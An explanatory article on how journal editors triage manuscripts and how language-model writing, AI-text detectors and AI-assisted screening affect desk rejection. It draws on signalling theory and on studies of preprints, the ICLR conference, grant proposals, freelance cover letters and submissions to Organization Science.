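# AI-written manuscripts, editorial triage and the fairness of AI-assisted screening at journals

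## What does an editor decide before peer review, and on what evidence?

Scholarly journals choose what to publish through peer review, in which researchers from the same field read a manuscript and advise the editor on it. First, an editor reads each submission, usually briefly, and decides whether to send it to reviewers. This decision is editorial triage, which some editors call desk review or pre-screening. A refusal at this stage is a desk rejection. Bakker and Kasper, in *Stop Formatting Before the Desk Reject*, put the usual desk rejection rate at flagship journals at 40–80% of manuscripts.

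At triage, an editor has to infer the quality of the research from the manuscript, including its prose. Fluent English used to take skill, time or a paid copyeditor. A language model (an AI system, trained on text, that can write, rewrite and assess prose) can now produce it with little effort or expense. Some journals and conferences have responded with software that estimates whether a model wrote a text, or with models that assess the manuscript themselves. How much this matters depends on what editors do at triage and what evidence they use.

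### One manuscript, from submission to decision

*Opening the black box* (Walshe and Ashby, 2025) describes how *Palliative Medicine*, a journal on the care of people with serious illness, screens manuscripts. After an author uploads the files, the journal office takes two to four days to check that they open and that both mandatory checklists are there. Nobody judges the science yet, and the staff are fairly relaxed about formatting. The manuscript then goes to five screening editors, who are clinicians and researchers and typically do this work on evenings and weekends. They decline about two thirds of the manuscripts they see and aim to finish screening within three weeks.

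If a manuscript is among the third that survive triage, an editor invites reviewers. Each has two weeks to answer, but most never do, and the journal increasingly has to invite more than 20 people to get two reviewers. The search can take from a week to more than six months. The submission system displays "Awaiting referee selection" during both triage and the search, so the author cannot tell which is under way. Reviewers who agree have three weeks to assess the question, methods, reporting and interpretation. Their recommendations are advisory. The editor weighs them, sometimes with help from a statistical editor, and rejects the paper, asks for major or minor revisions or, rarely, accepts it as it stands.

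Other journals divide the work differently. *Desk Rejection Decisions* (Künzli, von dem Knesebeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at the *International Journal of Public Health*, where three chief editors take turns making almost all the triage decisions, each for a month at a time. Manuscripts that pass go to a handling editor, an associate editor who knows the subject, finds the reviewers and runs the review.

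At *Science*, editors reject some submissions at once and send most of the others to a board of several hundred outside scientists, who read them quickly and return a numeric score. According to the Science and Humanity Lab's *Five years of submissions to Science and Science Advances*, the journal received 68,047 manuscripts between 2015 and 2019. Editors rejected 20,755 immediately and another 35,447 after the board's quick read. They sent the remaining 11,845 to full peer review, and the journal accepted 4,181 of those. About 83% of submissions therefore never reached peer reviewers, and CU Boulder's *Want to get published in a top-tier journal?* gives nearly 75% for the sister journal *Science Advances*. Because the board members are outside experts, as peer reviewers are, triage is harder to distinguish from review at *Science* than at *Palliative Medicine*.

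### What the editor weighs in a short reading

The screening editors at *Palliative Medicine* consider:

- scope: whether the paper suits the journal and its readers
- novelty: whether the research question is new enough
- method: whether the design is sound and supports the conclusions
- fit with the literature: whether the paper engages with existing international evidence and adds to it
- clarity: whether the text meets a baseline standard

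Wall, Emmelin and colleagues (2021), in *Global Health Action at 15*, give a similar list for their own journal: scope, new evidence, methodology and readability. They write that substandard language often distracts from a paper's message, and that sending such a paper to reviewers does a disservice to everyone involved. The editor may reasonably reject it, or tell the authors to pay for professional language editing and resubmit with no promise of review.

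Editors vary in how much of a manuscript they read. At the *Pakistan Journal of Medical Sciences*, where 70–80% of submissions go no further than triage, editors mostly decide from the abstract and read the full text in only a few cases, according to Jawaid and Jawaid (2019), in *Common reasons for not accepting manuscripts for further processing after editor's triage*. Nikolić (2026), in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, considers this typical, describing triage as one editor's quick look at the title and abstract, usually with no stated reasons and no appeal. Tang, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *Desk review explained*, object that desk review is "rarely quick or casual". The disagreement is hard to settle because Nikolić's argument is conceptual and he did not measure how long editors take. Practice probably differs a good deal between a journal with full-time staff and one that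 clinicians run in their spare time.

Some criteria also leave more to taste than others. An editor can usually tell from an abstract whether a paper on hospice nursing belongs in a palliative care journal, but novelty is more subjective. Künzli and colleagues tested how often three chief editors of one journal agreed when they had to judge it. In November 2024, one editor triaged 30 consecutive submissions for real, while the other two made mock decisions on the same manuscripts without seeing the first editor's. They rejected 14, 24 and 18 manuscripts. All three agreed on only 13 (43%), compared with about 27% if they had decided at random with the same rejection rates.

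The editors disagreed mainly because they weighted "soft" criteria such as originality and relevance differently. Agreement rose to 67% after each editor sought second opinions on some of the disputed or doubtful cases, though two of them did so by reading the others' decisions and reasons. The sample was small, at thirty manuscripts from one journal, but the editors had shared the job for years.

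### Two ways to get it wrong

An editor can send a weak paper to reviewers or reject a strong one at the desk. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model this decision mathematically. Each manuscript has a true quality θ, and quality across all manuscripts follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The editor cannot observe θ but forms an impression D from a short reading. D equals θ plus random error with standard deviation σ, and the editor sends the paper out for review if D reaches a threshold d.

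Suppose the threshold is average quality, d = 0, and a good paper has θ = 1. The editor wrongly rejects it about 16% of the time if σ = 1, and about 31% of the time if the reading is noisier, with σ = 2. The editor wrongly sends a poor paper with θ = −1 to reviewers at the same rates. Raising the threshold stops more poor papers but also rejects more good ones. To reduce both errors at once, the editor needs a more accurate impression of the paper, which means a smaller σ.

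Wall and colleagues tried to measure both errors. They gave three experienced academics 100 manuscripts from 2020, half of them desk-rejected and half sent to review, without disclosing the outcomes. A majority of the three would have sent out 12 of the 50 desk rejections. One was a study of caesarean section data, written in response to a call from the World Health Organization, which the editors had thought better suited to a regional journal. A majority would also have rejected 16 of the 50 papers that the editors sent out, including a survey on willingness to take up health insurance that all three found shallow.

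The figures 12 and 16 are arguably not accurate error counts, because the standard used to judge errors was itself unreliable.

Individually, the three academics rejected between 36 and 62 papers out of 100, and reviewers and editors later accepted 8 of the 16 papers that the majority thought unfit for review. These numbers measure disagreement between competent readers at least as much as error.

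Later citations offer another check on editors' decisions. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports on a study by Kyle Siler and colleagues of 1,008 submissions to three leading medical journals. Editors rejected 722 of them at the desk. On average, the 62 accepted papers drew more citations than the rejected papers that were published elsewhere, so the journals' decisions had some predictive value. Yet the journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, 12 of them at the desk. This is partly because desk rejections made up 72% of all submissions, and citations are only a rough guide to importance.

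Sending a weak paper out for review uses reviewers' time, which is scarce. At the *International Journal of Public Health* fewer than 5% of invited scientists now agree to review, against about 35% before the pandemic, and a handling editor invites 20 to 40 people to get two reports. The author also waits months for a rejection. Most such papers then go to another journal and take up a second set of reviewers' time, which Künzli and colleagues call the "rejection cascade". Bergstrom and Gross add that journals draw on a common pool of reviewers, so a journal gets the whole benefit of each review it requests but shares the harm of depleting the pool with every other journal. They therefore expect editors to desk-reject less often than would be best for the research community.

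When an editor wrongly rejects a strong paper, its author loses the most. Bakker and Kasper point out that authors have already completed cover letters, funding statements, questionnaires and formatting templates, and have to redo much of this work for the next journal. Readers get the paper later, and the first journal loses it. Rejected papers are usually published elsewhere, though. In Siler's sample, 757 of the 946 eventually appeared in other journals.

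Editors have more reason to notice when they send a weak paper to review than when they desk-reject a strong one, because reviewers complain and the weak paper's rejection shows up in the journal's records. After their study, Künzli and colleagues introduced a routine second opinion for papers about to go to review. They did not extend it to desk rejections because there are too many of them, at 70–90% of submissions. The new check can therefore catch weak papers before review, but not strong papers that are about to be desk-rejected.

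### Three things "AI" can mean here

An author may use a language model for anything from correcting articles and prepositions to drafting whole sections. Nikolić, for instance, declares that he used Anthropic's model Claude to edit the language of his manuscript and to format and organise it.

AI-assisted screening covers two kinds of tools. The journal may run an AI-text detector, which estimates how much of a text a language model wrote. The journal or a reviewer may also have a language model judge the paper's scope, novelty and methods. Before ChatGPT, *Automated scholarly paper review* (2021) described many publishers using AI to help check format, topic and plagiarism. A model that judges content takes on more of the editor's own work. Nikolić thinks such tools could record the grounds of a decision more consistently than a hurried editor does, or could bring in criteria that nobody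 has disclosed or examined.

A researcher might use a model to correct the English in a sound study. A detector might then flag the corrected text, while a model used to judge manuscripts might rate the same manuscript highly. An editor can't use the flag to assess the sample size or the rating to determine who wrote the sentences.

An AI detector scores text from 0% (fully human-written) to 100% (fully AI-generated). Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used a detector called Pangram in *More Versus Better*, their study of the management journal *Organization Science*, where submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT's release. Pangram, a deep-learning model trained on human and AI text, splits a manuscript into stretches of about 400 words and scores each one. The researchers averaged these scores, weighted by length. An abstract usually fits into a single stretch, so its score mixes the detector's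 confidence that the author used AI with how much of the text AI seems to have touched. The researchers treated scores below 15% as little or no AI writing and scores above 70% as mainly AI-generated, though they call these cut-offs judgment calls. Their own editorial, which had light AI copyediting, scored 8.8%.

Anyone who turns the score into a yes-or-no flag has to choose a cut-off, and then two error rates matter:

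- False positive rate = human-written texts that the detector flags ÷ all human-written texts
- Miss rate = AI-written texts that the detector passes ÷ all AI-written texts

A higher cut-off lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate. Pangram's developers trained it to make false positives rarer than misses. Gartenberg and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by the economists Jabarian and Imas, who found that it flagged fewer than one human text in a thousand and missed between 4.5 and 38 AI texts in a thousand. The AI texts came from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, which newer ones have since replaced. Both rates also depend on classing every text as either human or AI. A manuscript that a researcher wrote and a model then tidied is neither, and whether a flag on it counts as an error depends on what the journal set out to detect.

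### Scoring the prose itself

Researchers who study manuscripts in bulk also need a measure of the writing that does not depend on who produced it. Gartenberg and colleagues use several, and the best known is Flesch Reading Ease. Microsoft's *About Flesch Kincaid Readability and level statistics* gives the formula:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − (1.015 × ASL) − (84.6 × ASW)

ASL is the average sentence length in words, and ASW is the average number of syllables per word. A higher score means easier reading, and Microsoft suggests 60 to 70 for most documents.

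The sentence "The drug eased pain in most of the patients we treated" has 11 words and 13 syllables, so ASL is 11 and ASW is 13 ÷ 11, or about 1.18. Its score is 206.835 − 11.165 − 99.982, or 95.7. "Administration of the medication reduced pain in the majority of participants" also has 11 words, but it has 25 syllables, so its score is 206.835 − 11.165 − 192.273, or 3.4. The two sentences mean much the same thing, but the second scores 92 points lower because its words have more syllables.

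The formula measures only sentence length and syllables per word, not grammar, accuracy or logic. Replacing "most" with "none" in the first sentence would mean that the drug doesn't work, but the score would still be 95.7.

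## Does good writing tell an editor anything about the research?

A manuscript in flawless English may come from a careful research team, or from a careless one with a good copyeditor. The English helps an editor at triage only if careful teams produce it more often than careless ones. Economists have a theory of when a visible feature indicates a hidden quality, and it predicts fairly clearly what happens once the feature becomes very easy to produce.

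### When a signal sorts

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who has to judge applicants without knowing how productive they are. The employer can see some things that applicants can't change, such as their age, and others that they can change by spending money, time or effort, such as their education. Spence called only the second kind "signals". He argued that a signal distinguishes good applicants from poor ones only if the good ones have to spend less to acquire it. If everyone has to spend the same, everyone makes the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from the signal.

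In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A quantity y of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

- A less productive worker who meets the requirement ends up with 2 − y*, and one who ignores it keeps 1. Ignoring it is better if y* is more than 1.
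- A more productive worker who meets the requirement ends up with 2 − y*/2. That is better than 1 if y* is less than 2.

With any requirement between 1 and 2, the more productive workers get the education, the less productive ones don't, and the employer guesses right about both. Education in this example sorts people without making anyone more productive.

More generally, if each unit of education costs less productive applicants a₁ and more productive applicants a₂, the requirement has to lie between 1/a₁ and 1/a₂ to sort them. When the two costs are equal, no such requirement exists. But if both costs fell to a tenth, the employer could in theory still sort applicants by asking for between 10 and 20 units instead of between 1 and 2. It is hard to raise the requirement for prose in the same way, because a text without errors cannot become more correct. Spence noted that sorting requires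 enough available levels of the signal within the right range of costs.

Polished writing may once have loosely met Spence's condition. Researchers who understand their results well probably find them easier to explain, and experienced researchers know the conventions and have colleagues who read their drafts. But much of the difficulty of writing polished prose is unrelated to the research. It depends on the author's first language and on whether the department pays for copyediting, so polish was a noisy signal even when it was hard to produce.

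Spence also described a situation in which everybody acquires the signal and the employer learns nothing from it. Each applicant acquires it because the employer would assume that anyone without it was a poor worker. Since nobody applies without it, the employer never sees evidence against that assumption. The result is "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". A journal could likewise keep expecting flawless English of every author long after it had stopped helping editors distinguish good research from bad.

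A language model lowers the cost of good prose for almost everyone, but it need not help everyone equally. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, wrote a model of this for job applications and start-up pitches:

s = a + eₙ + G·e_g + ε

Here s is the quality of the pitch, a is the writer's effort, eₙ is the writer's real expertise and ε is noise. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't, and e_g is the lift that AI gives this writer. The evaluator sees s and wants to know eₙ. AI makes s a worse guide to eₙ if the lift has little to do with expertise or is somewhat larger for novices. It makes s a better guide if experts gain far more than novices, because that widens the quality gap between their pitches.

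In the experiments that accompany the model, job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors about the writers' expertise by 4–9% on average, which is far from a complete loss of accuracy. It reduced errors about writers from non-English-speaking countries, among whom experts gained more from it than novices did. However, pitches are much shorter than research papers, and the evaluators were asked to judge the writers' expertise, whereas an editor has to judge a particular study.

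### What cheap polish does to the odds

An example with invented numbers shows how polished writing can lose most of its value as a signal while its absence still counts against an author. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions, 300 strong and 700 weak. Before language models, 70% of the strong papers and 30% of the weak ones are polished. With them, the figures rise to 95% and 85%.

| Invented example | Before | After |
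|---|---|---|
| Strong papers with polish | 210 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| Weak papers with polish | 210 of 700 | 595 of 700 |
| Chance that a polished paper is strong | 210 ÷ 420 = 50% | 285 ÷ 880 = 32% |
| Chance that an unpolished paper is strong | 90 ÷ 580 = 16% | 15 ÷ 120 = 12.5% |

An editor who knew nothing about a paper would give it a 30% chance of being strong. Polished writing used to raise that chance to 50%, because it was 2.3 times as common among strong papers as among weak ones (70% versus 30%). It now raises the chance only to 32%, because it is only 1.1 times as common among strong papers (95% versus 85%).

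Unpolished writing is still a sign of weak research, and a slightly stronger one than before. Suppose the editor rejects every unpolished paper. Under the old conditions, this removes 490 weak papers and 90 strong ones. Under the new conditions, it removes 105 weak papers and 15 strong ones, so a smaller share of the rejected papers are strong. But it leaves the editor with 880 papers, 595 of them weak, and no help in telling which. The 15 strong but unpolished papers also face more suspicion than such papers did when many other good ones were rough.

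An editor who hasn't noticed the change does even worse. An editor who still assumes that half of polished papers are strong would expect 440 strong papers among the 880, but would find 285.

The numbers are arbitrary, and they hold the quality and number of submissions fixed. The example still shows that an editor would need to know how much more common polish is among strong papers than among weak ones. It isn't enough to know that AI-assisted papers are often weak, or that most authors now use AI. The comparison is difficult to make because somebody first has to establish which papers are strong.

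### The same research in better prose

Polished prose can influence editors even when it is no guide to the quality of the research. A reader who enjoys the prose may think better of the research as a result, which psychologists call a halo effect. Researchers can test for this effect by changing a paper's prose, leaving the research alone, and seeing whether readers judge the paper differently. To learn whether polished papers contain better research, they would have to compare different papers.

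For an experiment in *Writing Matters* (2023), Feld, Lines and Ross collected 30 papers from 22 economics PhD students in New Zealand, only four of whom had English as their first language. Two professional language editors worked on each paper for about six hours in total, mainly on the title, abstract and introduction. They tried to make the text easier to understand, for instance by using simpler words and keeping each paragraph to one idea. The editors did not have the expertise to change the economics, and the students checked that the edits had preserved the meaning.

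Thirty economists then judged ten papers each, five in the original version and five after editing. No economist saw both versions of the same paper. All had refereed for journals, and four were journal editors. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about writing, and only six guessed it. The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, so the experiment is closer to a short reading at triage than to peer review.

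A separate panel of 18 writing experts confirmed that the editing had worked, rating the edited versions 1.22 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The economists' opinion of the papers as economics rose too, by less:

- They rated overall quality 0.4 points higher on the same scale, or 0.20 standard deviations.
- The chance they gave of accepting the paper for a conference rose by 8.4 percentage points, from about 59%.
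- The chance they gave of its appearing in a good journal rose by 4.1 points, from about 33%.
- The chance they gave of desk-rejecting it fell by 5.1 points, from about 48%, but this result was not statistically significant.

The desk-rejection result bears most directly on triage, but it is also the least certain. Its standard error is 3.4 points, so it is compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1 or 2. The economists were also saying what they would do, not making real editorial decisions. Still, all the estimates point the same way, and better prose seems likely to help a paper avoid desk rejection.

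Feld and colleagues found larger gains among the 15 papers that were originally worst written. The stated chance of conference acceptance rose by 11.1 points for these papers and by 5.8 for the other 15. One would expect this, but with so few papers a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

The economists' preference for the edited papers has at least two explanations more charitable than bias. Clear writing helps a hurried reader find the contribution, so some economists may simply have understood the edited papers better. Others may have sensibly inferred that people who write carefully tend to do careful research. If that is true of economists in general, the inference would usually be right, but it failed here because somebody else had improved the writing. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from a halo effect. It does show that a day's work by outsiders can change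 expert opinion of unchanged research, and a language model now offers similar help for almost nothing.

An older experiment found the opposite. In 1980, J. Scott Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and experts thought less of the research when the text was easier to read. Feld and colleagues trust their own result more because they used 30 whole papers and professional editors, and they suspect that attitudes to plain writing have changed since. The disagreement matters for what follows because many studies of scientific prose measure how complicated it is, which may not show how good it is.

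### Two million preprints

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined how language models have affected scientific writing. They studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from three archives: arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

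To identify AI-assisted papers, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite abstracts from before 2023. They compared how often each word appeared in the originals and in the rewrites. If the word frequencies in a later abstract were close enough to those in the rewrites, they classed the paper as AI-assisted. They counted an author as an "adopter" from their first such paper.

They then followed 168,553 authors month by month, comparing adopters' output before and after adoption with that of similar non-adopters. After adoption, adopters posted 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN, relative to the comparison group. The increase was generally largest for authors whose names and institutions suggested that English was not their first language.

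These estimated gains may be somewhat too high. Researchers count as adopters only once a paper they post is flagged, and those who post more papers have more chances of being flagged. The recorded date of adoption will therefore tend to fall in a busy period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that productivity may affect this date. They report that the association stayed positive under other detection methods and thresholds, though its size varied. Even a much smaller increase would give editors more manuscripts to triage.

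The researchers next asked whether complex writing still correlated with good research. They measured complexity as the negative of the Flesch Reading Ease score, so longer sentences and longer words count as more complex. Their yes-or-no measure of quality was whether a preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

AI-assisted papers were more complex in all three archives. More complex papers were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The researchers found the same reversal when they measured syllables per word, present participles (as in "suggesting that...") or promotional language.

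Kusumegi and colleagues repeated the test on 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that makes its reviews public. This is a useful check because it includes rejected papers and uses reviewers' scores, from about 28,000 reports, as the outcome instead of publication. They found the same pattern and conclude that complex AI-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions".

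Under Spence's theory, we would expect the signal to weaken, not reverse. If polish became equally easy for everyone, complex papers should be no better and no worse than plain ones. One possible explanation for the negative relationship is that authors with thin results lean on the model more heavily. GPT-3.5 tended to make abstracts more complex, so complexity among AI-assisted papers may partly measure how much of the writing the author handed over. This is a guess, but it would explain why the relationship is positive in one group and negative in the other.

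An editor can't apply the finding directly, because doing so requires knowing which papers are AI-assisted, and submissions arrive with both groups mixed together.

### How far to trust the reversal

The study does not identify causes, as its authors say. Researchers chose whether to use a language model, and those who did may have differed from the others in experience, deadlines or type of project. The detector analyzed only abstracts and almost certainly missed authors who heavily edited the model's text. If those authors were also more careful, the papers it flagged would look worse than AI-assisted papers in general.

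Publication by June 2024 is also a rough measure of quality. A preprint from January 2023 had about 17 months to get through peer review, while one from April 2024 had two or three. Many unpublished papers in the data were still waiting to get through review. AI use was growing over the same period, so AI-assisted papers had less time on average. The researchers controlled for the month of posting and for the field, which should remove much of this problem. The ICLR scores avoid it.

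A harder problem to remove is that publication decisions and review scores both come from people who had read the prose. Suppose reviewers were impressed by complex writing even though it was unrelated to the quality of the research. Complex papers would still have been published more often, and the data on papers without AI would look the same. Reviewers in 2023 and 2024 may also have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style and marked down papers that had it, whatever the research was like, which could explain the reversal. In either case, the study would be measuring reviewers' tastes and would provide little evidence on whether complex writing had ever been a sign of good science.

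Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, partly test this on articles that UK universities submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment in which expert panels graded published research. The grades for individual articles no longer exist, so the researchers gave each article its department's average grade. Across 39,832 articles in health and life sciences, the correlation between these grades and average sentence length in the abstract ranged from −0.03 to 0.09 across fields. For another 3,000 articles, which Thelwall had graded himself, the range was about 0 to 0.15.

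So sentence length carried little or no information about quality, even before ChatGPT. The comparison probably understates the link, because departmental averages blur the differences between individual articles and universities had already chosen what they considered their better work. But sentence length was still too weakly related to expert grades to sort submissions well.

Another problem is that the Flesch formula leaves out grammar, so it does not measure polish. Kusumegi and colleagues cite *Writing Matters* as earlier evidence that complex writing goes with scientific merit, but the language editors in that experiment made the papers simpler. The introductions went from a US school grade level of 15.3 to 14.7 on a readability formula closely related to Flesch's, and the economists liked the edited versions better. If anything, this is evidence against treating complexity as a sign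 of quality.

The study's data also end in June 2024, before models could reason at length or search the literature by themselves, and its detector was trained on prose from GPT-3.5. Its authors say that later models could amplify, alter or even reverse the effects. There is little reason to assume that GPT-3.5's habits, such as long words and trailing participles, are still a sign of weak papers.

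### Did reviewers notice?

Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, analysed 124,615 human reviews of 32,638 submissions to the same conference, ICLR, between 2018 and 2025. Zheng measured complexity by the use of long words, excluding technical terms so that a paper would not count as complex merely because its subject has a long name. Zheng then calculated how many standard deviations a paper's score rose when its abstract used one standard deviation more of these words, after accounting for other features such as length.

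| ICLR year | Human reviewers | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +0.142 | +0.080 |
| 2020 | +0.018 | +0.101 |
| 2022 | +0.080 | +0.113 |
| 2023 | +0.015 | +0.071 |
| 2024 | +0.024 | +0.063 |
| 2025 | −0.015 | +0.082 |

If human reviewers stop rewarding long words, either the reviewers or the papers may have changed. To tell which, Zheng used AI-generated reviews that other researchers had produced for papers from all eight years. Those researchers had used one model family and one set of instructions over a few weeks in early 2025, so the AI reviewer's standards were the same for every year. The AI reviewer rewarded long words about as much in the 2025 papers as in the 2018 papers, from which Zheng infers that the human reviewers had changed.

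The same analysis of 40 randomly chosen word lists found no comparable gap between human and AI scores, so a general drift in the scores is unlikely to explain the original gap. An explanation that is harder to rule out is that wordy papers really did contain weaker research after 2022, as Kusumegi and colleagues believe, and that human reviewers could see this while the AI reviewer could not. The human scores would then fall and the AI scores would stay the same, even if no human had changed their mind about long words.

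The timing also doesn't neatly match ChatGPT's release. The human figure had already fallen to +0.018 in 2020 and then recovered. It was near zero again for ICLR 2023, whose papers were written before ChatGPT came out. Zheng suggests that reviewers adjusted before authors did, but admits that an unrelated change of taste would look the same in the data.

The two ICLR studies are reasonably consistent. If complex prose helps papers written without AI and hurts papers written with it, the average effect across all papers could easily be close to zero, as Zheng estimates for 2024. Both studies also imply that editors and reviewers no longer learn much from how elaborate the prose is.

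They did not lose much, though. In 2018–2020, moving from the middle of the range to the top tenth in use of long words went with a review score only 0.075 standard deviations higher, and by 2023–2025 the difference was 0.002. Reviewers had stopped giving a small bonus for elaborate wording, and most of a paper's score had always depended on other things.

### Grant proposals and cover letters

Grant reviewers, like journal editors, have to judge research from a written account of it. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained confidential proposals that two large US universities had sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), including the unsuccessful ones. They estimated AI use from the wording of the abstracts and compared proposals by the same researcher with one another.

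At the NIH, proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use. At the NSF, there was no detectable difference. Reviewers at neither agency seem to have penalised AI-assisted writing, but the NIH result may not be due to the prose. Proposals with more AI use were also closer in subject to what the agency had recently funded, and reviewers may have preferred them for that reason. NIH awards whose abstracts showed more AI use produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, with no clear increase in highly cited ones.

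The best evidence that making writing easier can destroy its value as a signal comes from outside science. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post short coding jobs and workers apply with a proposed price and a brief letter. Before language models, employers valued letters that responded closely to the job description. A letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs where workers typically asked for between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailored letters, because they took more effort to write and the workers who sent them were more likely to complete the job.

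After language models spread, employers paid far less attention to whether a cover letter was tailored to the job, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete it. This is stronger evidence than a publication record can provide, because the measure of quality, whether someone finishes a piece of software, doesn't depend on whether a reader liked their cover letter.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model of the market before ChatGPT and describe an extreme case, so they suggest who would lose but don't measure what happened.

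Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website around April 2023, when it gave some workers a button that wrote a tailored letter. The workers whose own letters had been the least tailored gained the most from the button. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer then fell by 52%, and the fall was larger among employers with recent hiring experience. Employers also gave more weight to workers' records on the site.

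Employers could not see who had used the button, and the link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for letters workers wrote without it. A worker who still spent half an hour on a letter got less credit for it because others could produce something similar with a click. Authors who polish their own manuscripts may also get less credit for that work.

The change is probably smaller and slower at journals than in this market. A tailored letter at least showed that the applicant had read the job description, while correct English shows less about a clinical trial, so editors had less information to lose. Editors also learn less from experience. Spence's employers correct their beliefs by seeing how their hires turn out, whereas editors hear mostly about the weak papers they sent to review and seldom about the strong ones they rejected. They may therefore keep distrusting bad prose long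 after they have stopped trusting good prose.

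## Do AI-written manuscripts get past the editor's desk?

If prose no longer helps editors tell strong papers from weak ones, weak papers written by language models may reach reviewers more often. Hansen (2026), in *Symbolic scarcity and epistemic waste*, argues that models can now produce text that is grammatical, organised and fluent enough to pass triage "even when the underlying contribution is shallow". Expert reviewers would then have to do the sorting that editors used to do. The argument is theoretical, and Hansen presents the shift as a "structural inevitability", not a measured effect. Hansen also concedes that evidence on desk rejection and acceptance rates is limited because journals have not released systematic data.

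About six weeks after Hansen's article came out, the management journal *Organization Science* published data of this kind.

### Five years of submissions to one journal

Gartenberg and colleagues all edit the journal they studied, and one of them, Lamar Pierce, is its editor-in-chief. They analysed 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 and used Pangram to give each abstract an AI score. Submissions from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 served as a baseline, and nearly all of their abstracts scored as human-written. By February 2026, most submissions showed at least some AI writing.

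Because an abstract is a small part of a paper, the researchers also scored each section of 230 full manuscripts. They deliberately included many with high scores: 77 of the abstracts were above 70%, 49 were between 30% and 70%, and 104 were below 30%. When the abstract scored above 70%, the rest of the paper usually had high scores too, especially the introduction, theory and discussion. Individual papers varied more, and some with low-scoring abstracts had a lot of AI text in the body. Abstract scores are therefore good enough for comparing large groups of papers but can be misleading for a single paper.

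Submissions rose 42% from January 2022–November 2023 to January 2024–November 2025, about twice the rise during the COVID-19 pandemic. Gartenberg and colleagues call the first period "before ChatGPT", but ChatGPT was released about halfway through it, so the 42% figure may understate the growth.

They attribute nearly all of the growth to AI, because submissions with little or no AI writing fell while every other category rose. That is plausible, but some of the AI-assisted papers would surely have been written anyway, since the fall suggests that many authors switched to writing with AI.

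Career incentives seem to have contributed. The University of Texas at Dallas ranks business schools by how much they publish in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 schools whose output in these journals had grown most after the ranking began in 2005, and matched them with 48 schools that had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, monthly submissions from the responsive schools rose by 0.10 per school relative to the others, or about one extra paper a year. Papers with AI scores above 15% accounted for all of this difference. Excluding schools in mainland China and Hong Kong lowers the estimate to 0.07 and makes it less certain.

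### What happened at the desk

At *Organization Science*, a managing editor first checks for plagiarism and other obvious problems. A deputy editor then reads the manuscript and either rejects it or passes it to a senior editor, who knows the subject better and can also reject it without review. The table shows what happened to submissions after ChatGPT's release. Each percentage is a share of the submissions in its row. An invitation to revise and resubmit usually precedes acceptance.

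| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Sent to review | Invited to revise and resubmit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 56.3% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 61.1% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 43.2% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 30.4% | 3.2% |

Editors desk-rejected 736 of the 1,190 papers that scored above 30% (about 62%) and 1,504 of the 3,525 that scored lower (about 43%), a gap of 19 percentage points. Gartenberg and colleagues write that papers above the 30% mark had desk rejection rates "nearly 30 percentage points higher", but that is true only of papers scoring above 70%.

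Even with the smaller gap, heavy AI writing was associated with a worse chance of passing triage at this journal, but light AI writing was not. Papers scoring 15–30% had the lowest desk rejection rate, and a difference this large from the 0–15% group would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that these authors may have kept control of the writing and used AI as a helper, though they may also have differed in experience or topic.

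The table counts a paper as heavily AI-written only if Pangram flags it. If an author had a model draft a paper and then rewrote the text well enough to get past both Pangram and the editor, the table would list it as a human-written paper that passed triage. Such papers would best support Hansen's argument, but nobody knows how many there are.

### The papers that got through

Editors still sent 144 of the 473 papers scoring above 70% to review. Triage reduced the share of such papers from 10% of submissions to 6% of the papers that reached reviewers. If their share of submissions doubled to 20% and editors kept sending the same proportion of each group to review, these papers would make up about 12% of those in review.

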